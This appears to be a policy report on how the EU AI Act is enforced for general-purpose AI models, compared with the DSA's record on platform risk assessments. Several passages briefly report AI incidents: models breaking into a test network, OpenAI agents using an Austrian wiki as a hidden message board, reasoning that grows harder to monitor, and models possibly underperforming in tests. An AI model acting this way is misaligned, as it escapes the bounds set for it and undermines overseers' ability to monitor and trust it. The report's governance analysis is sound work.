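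The AI Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office an alert, which requires a simple majority of its 60 members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also ask for information about a model if a third of its members support the request. The AI Office has two weeks after an alert to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre reports in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The DSA has no comparable body. The panel is useful because its members can raise a concern that the Commission might prefer to avoid for political reasons, but an alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

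The Commission can also receive warnings from people closer to the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers to report a model's developer. The public can use a complaint tool to report AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as chatbots, but not the models behind them.

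### From a test result to an order

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised concern about that risk. It cannot order better safeguards just because a model report is weak, although it could fine the provider for breaching Article 55. Orders to restrict or withdraw a model do not expressly depend on an evaluation, but the Commission would need good evidence to defend such an order in court.

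The provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the model had broken into the test network, for example, the provider might promise to check the identity of everyone who uses the model's advanced hacking abilities. The Commission could make that promise binding and take no further action.

For urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can keep a model off the market if it finds a likely breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The DSA itself grants a similar power. The AI Act has no express equivalent for models, so a provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that only legislators could grant. This argument is reasonable, because an implementing regulation is supposed to set out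 procedures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the AI Act already allows it to restrict a model, and that interim measures only let it do so earlier.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The regulation sets no deadline for the final decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

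### How long do DSA cases take?

The Commission imposed its first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million. It had opened the case in December 2023, so the decision took almost two years. X had broken the rules in three ways:

- Its blue checkmarks misled users about whether it had verified an account.
- Its public archive of adverts was inadequate.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

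None of these breaches concerned the risk assessment or mitigation duties in Articles 34 and 35. The Commission had also questioned X's handling of illegal content and disinformation when it opened the case, but it left those questions for later.

The TikTok Lite case did concern a missing risk assessment, and it was much quicker. The Commission closed it in August 2024, 105 days after opening it, by accepting TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw the app's rewards from the EU. But a decision that accepts commitments does not establish a breach, so this one gave other platforms little guidance on what an adequate assessment contains.

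By the end of 2025, the Commission had not fined any platform for a bad risk assessment. Its preliminary findings in 2026 on TikTok's addictive design and Meta's scam adverts come closer to the central duties, but they are not decisions. The investigation into Grok, which the Commission opened in January 2026 according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), was still open in early December.

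The breaches in the X decision were easier to prove than an inadequate election risk assessment. The Commission can check whether researchers can get the data, but to show that a risk assessment was inadequate, it has to argue about what a competent company would have noticed.

A two-year case would be a more serious problem for AI models. A developer that releases a model every six weeks would release about 17 in that time, so an order to withdraw the first would achieve almost nothing. A fine could still deter the company from repeating its mistake, but to prevent harm from the model under investigation, the Commission would have to use interim measures or get commitments as quickly as it did from TikTok.

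### The first four months of AI Act enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. In EU law that phrase often means the company may decline to answer, and the 2026 Digital Omnibus uses it this way for AI systems. But Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't allow model providers to decline. The Commission can fine a provider for the refusal itself, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

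More than 30 providers received requests, according to Cornelißen. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, described one set of questions about safety and security and another about copyright and transparency. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions on their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the questions covered external evaluation, how providers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

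The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Formal requests were therefore partly a way to reach companies that had not been talking to the AI Office. This fits the Commission's earlier warning that companies outside the AI Code might receive more requests.

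OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to the Office, but the relationship changed after the hacking incidents during their tests in the summer. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then, OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because providers must file such reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

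OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to an October Euronews report cited by Constantin. The Office wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

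Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission takes that approach, its first AI Act cases will begin with whether a company assessed risk properly, the kind of question it avoided in its first DSA fine. It will also have to overcome the Act's exemption for testing. Showing that a provider reported an incident late or gave the Commission misleading information would be easier, though the same exemption may affect a case about late reporting. A case about misleading answers would do less to clarify what a good risk assessment is, but it would establish early that companies have to tell the AI Office the truth.

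### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The new arrangements mostly concern products built on models, and leave the Commission's powers over the models themselves unchanged. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising two kinds of AI system:

- systems whose provider also developed the model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products
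- systems that are part of a very large platform, or that are themselves designated as one

Grok on X falls into the second category, and probably also into the first, since X and xAI belong to the same group. The DSA team still supervises X as a platform. That team and the AI Office are both part of the Commission, so the new law sets out which one examines a system first. For an AI system inside a very large platform, the "first point of entry" is the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit under the DSA. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

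This order avoids duplicate work if the platform has assessed the AI system properly. But in Grok's case, officials would have started from risk reports that contained no mention of the chatbot. If a platform's report omits the system, the AI Office should not wait for the DSA team, and nothing in the Omnibus requires it to.

The two teams also cannot freely share evidence. According to the Omnibus's preamble, they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the DSA team found messages at X showing that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, the AI Office would probably have to request those messages again under its own powers. The rule protects companies from investigations that expand beyond their original question, but it also reduces the advantage of having a single regulator.

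The AI Office has gained stronger powers over these systems than it has over models. It can inspect business premises in the EU, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It could therefore enter OpenAI's European offices to investigate ChatGPT as a system, but it has no express power to enter them to investigate the underlying model. The Office may use what it finds there only for the purposes of the AI Act. Because the Act also contains the rules on models, the Office could arguably use the evidence in a case about the model, but a court would object if it had invented a concern about the chatbot to justify the inspection.

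### Does the Commission have enough people?

Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen said the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* suggests the number has since grown. The think tank Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* That is four times the 40 who worked on AI safety, though the categories may not match exactly.

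Very large platforms pay a yearly fee for their own supervision under the DSA. The fee can reach 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income, and the first round was meant to raise about €45 million. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's fees because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the decisions stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this, and it did not object to the fee itself.

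Model providers pay no such fee, so the AI Office relies on the general EU budget to supervise them. The Omnibus lets it recover its costs when an AI *system* breaks the rules, but not when a model does. According to the preamble, the Commission should also give the Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it specifies no number. A fee on systemic-risk models would be sensible because each release adds to the Office's work without increasing its budget.

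Finding people with the right skills is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were cheap to run, but AISI needed outside specialists to build the simulated network. The AI Office would need people who can design tests of that quality and recognise when a model is underperforming.

The Commission can borrow some of this expertise. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has joined as lead scientific adviser, and the scientific panel can supply experts for evaluations. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. ENISA can help assess the risk of cyberattacks, but it has no comparable expertise in biological weapons or loss of control. For those risks, the Commission will rely more on its own small staff and on outside experts, some of whom also work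 for the companies it supervises.

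## Which failures of DSA risk assessment are likely to recur for AI models?

Reviewers have found serious faults in the three rounds of risk assessments that very large platforms have published under the DSA. The faults that come from letting a company judge itself will probably recur for AI models, while those that come from a lack of good tests are less likely to recur, at least for the risks of hacking and biological weapons.

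### What reviewers found in the platforms' reports

*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reviews the assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from all three rounds (2023 to 2025), concentrating on fundamental rights. The later assessments were better organised, and every platform except YouTube now has a separate section on fundamental rights, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content. No assessment covered all the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and most paid little attention to differences between countries and languages. X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages.

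ECNL studied a small sample of five platforms, chosen for their influence on public debate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* is broader but covers only the first round, in which 19 providers published assessments and audits. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls these an important step towards transparency. But it found that most neglected platform design and gave few figures, and that they revealed nothing new about the risks or whether the platforms' measures worked.

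The European Board for Digital Services could have filled some of these gaps, because it must report every year on the most prominent risks and the best ways to reduce them. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) compared the Board's first report with two rounds of assessments by social media platforms. Watolla found that the Board mostly summarised what companies and campaigners had written, without working out which risks were most common or which measures worked. Watolla also accuses the Board of covering only risks that had already occurred and ignoring foreseeable ones. This criticism is doubtful, because the sentence Watolla quotes as evidence seems to mean the opposite.

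All three reviews use public documents, but the Commission receives fuller versions. An article in Lawfare points out that cautious legal departments will try to publish no more than they must. The confidential versions may therefore include some of the missing figures. Confidentiality is less likely to explain larger omissions, such as X's failure to mention Grok.

### Companies judge themselves

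In its 2025 assessment, TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights "medium" but did not show how it judged the likelihood or severity of any particular harm. A platform has an obvious reason to avoid a "high" rating, which would require it to do more about the risk. X's 2024 report attributed much of the danger on its service to "bad actors" who may stay ahead of its controls. Watolla reads this as an attempt to shift responsibility away from X.

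Like the DSA, the AI Act leaves the first assessment of risk to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks in which 12 AI companies say how they will make that assessment. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important decisions, including whether to pause development.

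Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written promises rather than their conduct, and used their own criteria rather than those of the AI Code, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company fulfilled 18% of its legal duties. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding about vague wording matters more than the scores, because if a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, nobody can show that it broke the promise.

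The median company scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The AI Code should correct some of this, because signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring them and checking that the process works. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code, the Commission published a legal analysis of this requirement with a checklist for companies. The analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), describes the allocation of responsibilities as the part of the Code most in need of clarification.

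However, these people still work for the company. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society organisations complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on test results and the amount of computation used.

Self-serving judgements will almost certainly recur, because the AI Act, like the DSA, requires companies to assess their own risks, and they have the same reasons to be lenient with themselves. Anthropic has arguably made one already, in its public statement about how much AI had sped up its research. METR could question that statement only because it had read the private version. The harm from such judgements will depend on how often outsiders have that access.

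### Auditors check the paperwork

The yearly audit was meant to be the outside check on platforms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first-round audit reports and was unimpressed. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook against the text of the DSA, adding Facebook's own definitions where it had them. Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. EY's contract ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, so EY could check whether Facebook met this deadline but not whether the DSA required a shorter one.

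The auditors treated systemic risk in much the same way. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score each risk, but apparently did not ask whether the scores were right. It also declined to give any assurance about the design of YouTube's algorithms. For Facebook and TikTok, the auditors reached no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35, because the Commission was already investigating and might find evidence against the platforms. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows this. Withholding a conclusion also defeats much of the purpose of an audit, since the auditors did not examine the duties most in doubt.

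FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the exception. It examined X's risk assessment despite an open investigation, and wrote that it had seen no evidence of a robust and effective process. X then replaced FTI with BDO (Albert 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*). Other audit firms will have noticed that the most critical of them lost its client, although the change does not prove that X wanted a gentler auditor.

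Audits may also be shallow because risk assessments are harder to audit than content moderation. KPMG, which audits TikTok, compared the second round of audits and found that most negative opinions concerned content moderation, such as how platforms handle complaints. The Commission's requests for information, by contrast, mainly concerned risk assessment and mitigation. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform answers complaints, but has no agreed standard for deciding whether the platform has correctly judged a risk to elections.

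This failure cannot recur in exactly the same form under the AI Act, because the Act requires no outside audit. The AI Code's external evaluators examine the model, so they can contradict a company without interpreting the law. The quality of these evaluators is still uncertain. The AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, which the Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

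Checks done only on paper are more likely to recur inside the companies. Under the AI Code, signatories must check every year whether they have followed their own frameworks. A reviewer who finds that the company ran every test it promised may have no reason to ask whether the tests were good, just as EY did not question Facebook's 72 hours. The AI Office could do the same if it has time to read model reports but not to test the models.

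### Categories stay vague

Watolla found that very few platforms define systemic risk, and those that do stay close to the DSA's wording. Without clear categories, platforms can combine harms that have little in common. TikTok gave all fundamental rights a single "medium" rating, so a reader cannot tell whether privacy or free expression is at greater risk. ECNL adds that platforms mostly assessed the most visible or least disputed rights. YouTube considered the risk of outsiders obtaining its users' data, but not how its own advertising system uses that data.

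Vagueness about which harms to assess is less of a problem for developers of AI models, because the AI Code specifies four risks. A company that must assess help with biological weapons, for example, knows what kind of harm to look for. But Stelling and colleagues found that the thresholds for these risks are often vague too. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what a company would have to measure. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can complete a laboratory task from 5% to 10%. Two honest assessors could agree on those figures and still disagree about whether the increase was "severe".

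Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that better science will not settle such questions, because what counts as "harmful" or as a good evaluation is partly a value judgement. This is right about the level of risk a society should accept. It is less convincing as a general objection to thresholds, because a company can still commit to a number in advance, and METR's template includes such a commitment for hacking.

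A short list of risks may also lead developers to overlook risks that are not on it. Most of the 12 companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. The Code requires signatories to consider other risks, but they can exclude many of them for not being specific to the most advanced models. Platforms could not exclude fundamental rights on that ground, yet they still covered them poorly. Hacker and colleagues doubt that developers will pay much attention to discrimination, and the platforms' record supports that doubt.

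Vague categories are likely to recur for fundamental rights and probably for manipulation. For weapons and hacking, the harm is clear enough, but how much of it a company will tolerate is still vague. Regulators can reduce this vagueness by insisting on measurable thresholds.

### Methods and metrics are missing

Platforms publish numbers, but often not the ones a reader needs. TikTok, for example, cites how much content it removes before anyone reports it, but does not estimate the total amount of illegal content. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether removing a million illegal posts would mean TikTok had caught about 90% of them or only 10%.

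X makes a stronger claim with less evidence. Users appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels, which limit how widely a post spreads, and X reversed 1% of the decisions they appealed. X interprets this as an accuracy of about 99%. But the figure only measures how often X upheld its own decisions on appeal, and it excludes posts that should have been labelled but weren't.

ECNL's own use of appeal figures also needs some care. YouTube reversed 51% of the moderation decisions that users appealed in the first half of 2025, and TikTok about 43%, although TikTok reports that its automated moderation is more than 98% accurate. Both TikTok figures can be true, because people mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong. A hypothetical system that made 100 million decisions with 98% accuracy would make 2 million mistakes, which could easily produce 1.3 million successful appeals.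 ECNL is more convincing when it points out that the platforms' risk assessments did not discuss the reversals.

Comparing platforms is even harder because they assess severity differently. Watolla found that Snapchat rates the severity of a risk on three levels, Pinterest on four, and Meta, TikTok and X on five, while Google uses no scale. The auditors were no more consistent, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes comparing their work on recommender systems as "comparing apples to artichokes". It attributes the inconsistency to the lack of formal guidance from the Commission, which left each platform and auditor to invent its own approach.

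AI developers start with far better measurements than platforms did. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the AI Code's four risks and ran them on 18 models, varying the wording of harmful requests and the setting in which the model received them. Nobody could run comparable tests of platforms' effects on civic discourse. But the scores depended heavily on how the researchers combined the results, and fell by 14 to 37 points when they used each model's worst results instead of its average. A developer that reports only the average could make a model look much safer than it is in the situation an attacker would choose.

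Small decisions about how to score a test can also change its result. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses another 30. It scores 70% under OpenAI's rule but 40% if refusals count as failures, so the choice of rule would determine whether it crosses a company's 50% threshold.

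*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds a similar problem in developers' biological tests, which differ between companies in their methods, in what they compare the model with, and in how they report results. The AI Office would struggle to tell from these tests which of two models is more dangerous.

AI risk assessments are therefore unlikely to lack metrics for biology and hacking, but the problem of metrics that can't be compared has already recurred. The remedy is much the same as for platforms. The regulator should specify what it wants companies to measure, which should be easier for AI because the AI Office would be choosing among existing tests.

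### Product design is ignored

In the first round of risk assessments, most platforms wrote about harmful posts and much less about the features that spread them or keep people online. Snap devoted seven pages to physical and mental well-being, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that these were largely about content. They left out the risk that Snapchat's Quick Add feature might recommend adults to children, and any harm that its map of users' locations might lead to. Platforms have good commercial reasons to focus on harmful posts, because they can delete them at little cost, while a feature that keeps teenagers watching may be a large part of their business.

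A model's developer cannot shift attention to other people's content so easily, because the model produces the output. Article 55 also requires adversarial testing, which has to examine misuse, so a developer that blamed malicious users for its model's harmful answers would be blaming something its tests should have covered.

Developers can still neglect the product around the model. GovAI finds that biological evaluations have mostly covered the public version, and have less consistently covered arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which give approved users abilities that others do not get. A laboratory with such access may receive answers that the public version would refuse to give, so a good result for the public version is little evidence that trusted access is safe.

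The DSA covers some of this for the largest products. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Böswald sees the DSA as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but considers the AI Act still necessary for the model itself. She recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. Otherwise, OpenAI could describe the model in one document and the search service in another, without explaining in either how the product's design changes the model's risks.

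This failure is therefore less likely to recur for models than for products built on them. It is most likely where a product is too small to fall under the DSA's risk assessment duties and the model's developer has not foreseen it.

### Safeguards appear without proof that they work

In its first risk assessment, TikTok highlighted a tool that lets teenagers and their parents limit daily screen time. Neither the assessment nor the audit addressed whether the tool worked. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, documents from litigation in the United States show that TikTok staff thought such tools would do little about harmful use by minors. TikTok evidently had relevant evidence that the DSA's process did not reveal.

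Platforms also use unproven measures to lower their own risk ratings. Facebook rated its risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them. These ratings may be correct, but readers cannot judge them without knowing what the safeguards achieved. The Board's list of platforms' measures does not help, because the Board declined to endorse them even as good practice.

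Testers can attack many of an AI model's safeguards directly, for instance by asking for help with hacking and counting how often the model refuses. Such a test has limits, but it gives much better evidence than a description of the safeguard. Developers therefore have less excuse than platforms for offering no evidence that their safeguards against misuse work.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies tend to promise in their frameworks to develop safeguards, rather than specifying them in advance. Testers cannot attack a safeguard that does not exist yet. Such promises were especially common for loss of control, where companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

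Companies have also been slow to put some promised safeguards in place. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly and had done worst on protecting model weights. The AI Code now sets a minimum security standard for signatories, so a signatory that neglects security risks more than damage to its reputation.

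The evidence for a safeguard can weaken quickly, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway. OpenAI treated the model's alignment, its trained disposition to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. Testers find alignment much harder to verify than how often a model refuses harmful requests.

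The AI Office seems to want evidence that safeguards work. The Commission found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and gave few public details of what was missing, but its questions offer some clues. According to Uuk, it asked about the incidents and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and safety practices as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are mostly about whether safeguards work, which suggests that the companies' first answers did not show this.

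Evidence from ordinary use could help show whether safeguards work. In July 2026, the AI Office and signatories of the AI Code discussed supplementing earlier tests with information about how models behave after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. But for loss of control, such evidence may arrive only after something has gone wrong. The failure to prove that safeguards work is therefore likely to recur for loss of control, but much less likely to recur for misuse.

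### Which forecasts have named authors made?

Named authors have mostly criticised AI companies' current practice rather than predicted that the failures of DSA risk assessment will recur. The table separates their claims from inferences based on the DSA record.

| Failure | Likely to recur for AI models? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies judge themselves | Yes | Inference; Martino Lena and the open letter already see the problem |
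| Auditors check paperwork | Not in outside tests, but probably in internal reviews | Inference |
| Vague categories | Yes for fundamental rights, less so for weapons and hacking | Hacker and colleagues on discrimination; otherwise inference |
| Missing metrics | No for hacking and biology, but comparison will be difficult | GovAI on biology; otherwise inference |
| Design ignored | Less for models than for products | Inference, with some support from GovAI |
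| Unproven safeguards | Yes for loss of control, less so for misuse | Inference, with support from Stelling and colleagues |

Several companies measure a model's risk relative to their competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry lower its standards over time. A company could release a dangerous model on the ground that a rival's is just as bad, and the rival could then do the same.

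ECNL expects DSA risk assessments to improve little unless the Commission specifies what data companies must disclose. If ECNL is right, repetition alone does not improve self-assessment, so AI developers will not learn to do it well just by writing more model reports.

Martino Lena proposes something similar for AI. The AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where companies make value judgements, such as how to count refusals, and each company would explain what it decided at each point. The Office could then see which companies made unusual choices and ask them why. This would make lenient choices much harder to hide among technical details, though it would not set any standard of safety.

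### Why AI assessments could turn out better

The AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to few companies, so the AI Office can get to know each of them, but having few providers did not lead to good reports under the DSA. Only 19 published assessments in the first round, hardly more than the 5 to 15 that the AI Code's drafters expected for the safety chapter. It probably matters more that AI developers sell similar products. The Commission can compare two language models on the same test, whereas the same DSA articles cover both online shops and social networks.

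AI developers also had relevant practices before the law required them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared the third draft of the Code's safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the draft's measures. Platforms had no comparable practice of publishing risk assessments when the DSA began to apply.

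This finding is compatible with SaferAI's low scores because the two studies measured different things. The Oxford researchers looked for any relevant passage and did not judge compliance, while SaferAI looked for specific commitments. Many companies have written something about most subjects, but few have made specific commitments. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues calculate that one that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

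| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. It is smallest for analysing risks, which suggests that even the leading companies have not yet found good methods for doing so.

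The AI Office can also test a model itself to disprove a company's claim, which is the best reason to expect better results than under the DSA. But a power to investigate does not guarantee results, and the AI Office will need to use its powers more quickly than the Commission has used its powers under the DSA. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under that law, of which 15 led to investigations and three to a conclusion.

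### Why they could turn out worse

Reviewers could identify failures in DSA risk assessments because platforms have to publish their assessments and audits. AI providers submit their model reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders cannot review them against the AI Code as ECNL reviewed the platforms' assessments. Published system cards only partly make up for this lack of access.

Publication has been a weak remedy for platforms, since three years of it improved the structure of the reports more than their content, but secrecy could be worse. FTI's criticism of X stayed on the public record after FTI lost the contract. If an AI developer stops working with a critical evaluator, there may be no public record of the criticism unless the evaluator has the right to publish it.

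The AI Act's lack of a compulsory audit matters less than one might expect, because the first DSA audits examined so little. But without that requirement, a company that would never invite an auditor like FTI does not have to accept one. Outside testing still depends partly on goodwill. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but a regulator cannot rely on a check that a company can offer or withhold as it chooses.

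Faster model releases make all these weaknesses harder to correct. A platform has a year between assessments to respond to criticism, but a developer may replace a model several times before a careful reviewer finishes reviewing the first version. If the developer reuses earlier work, a mistake in one assessment may also be repeated in the next few.

The DSA's approach assumes that companies can learn from their mistakes. Eder's "virtuous loop" of outside criticism and improvement needs several rounds to work, but Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which leaves little opportunity for that kind of learning. A platform that underestimates how a feature affects teenagers can change it later, though some teenagers will already have been harmed. The loop could work tolerably well for a model that discriminates against job applicants, but the criticism has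 to come before release if a model might help someone start an epidemic.
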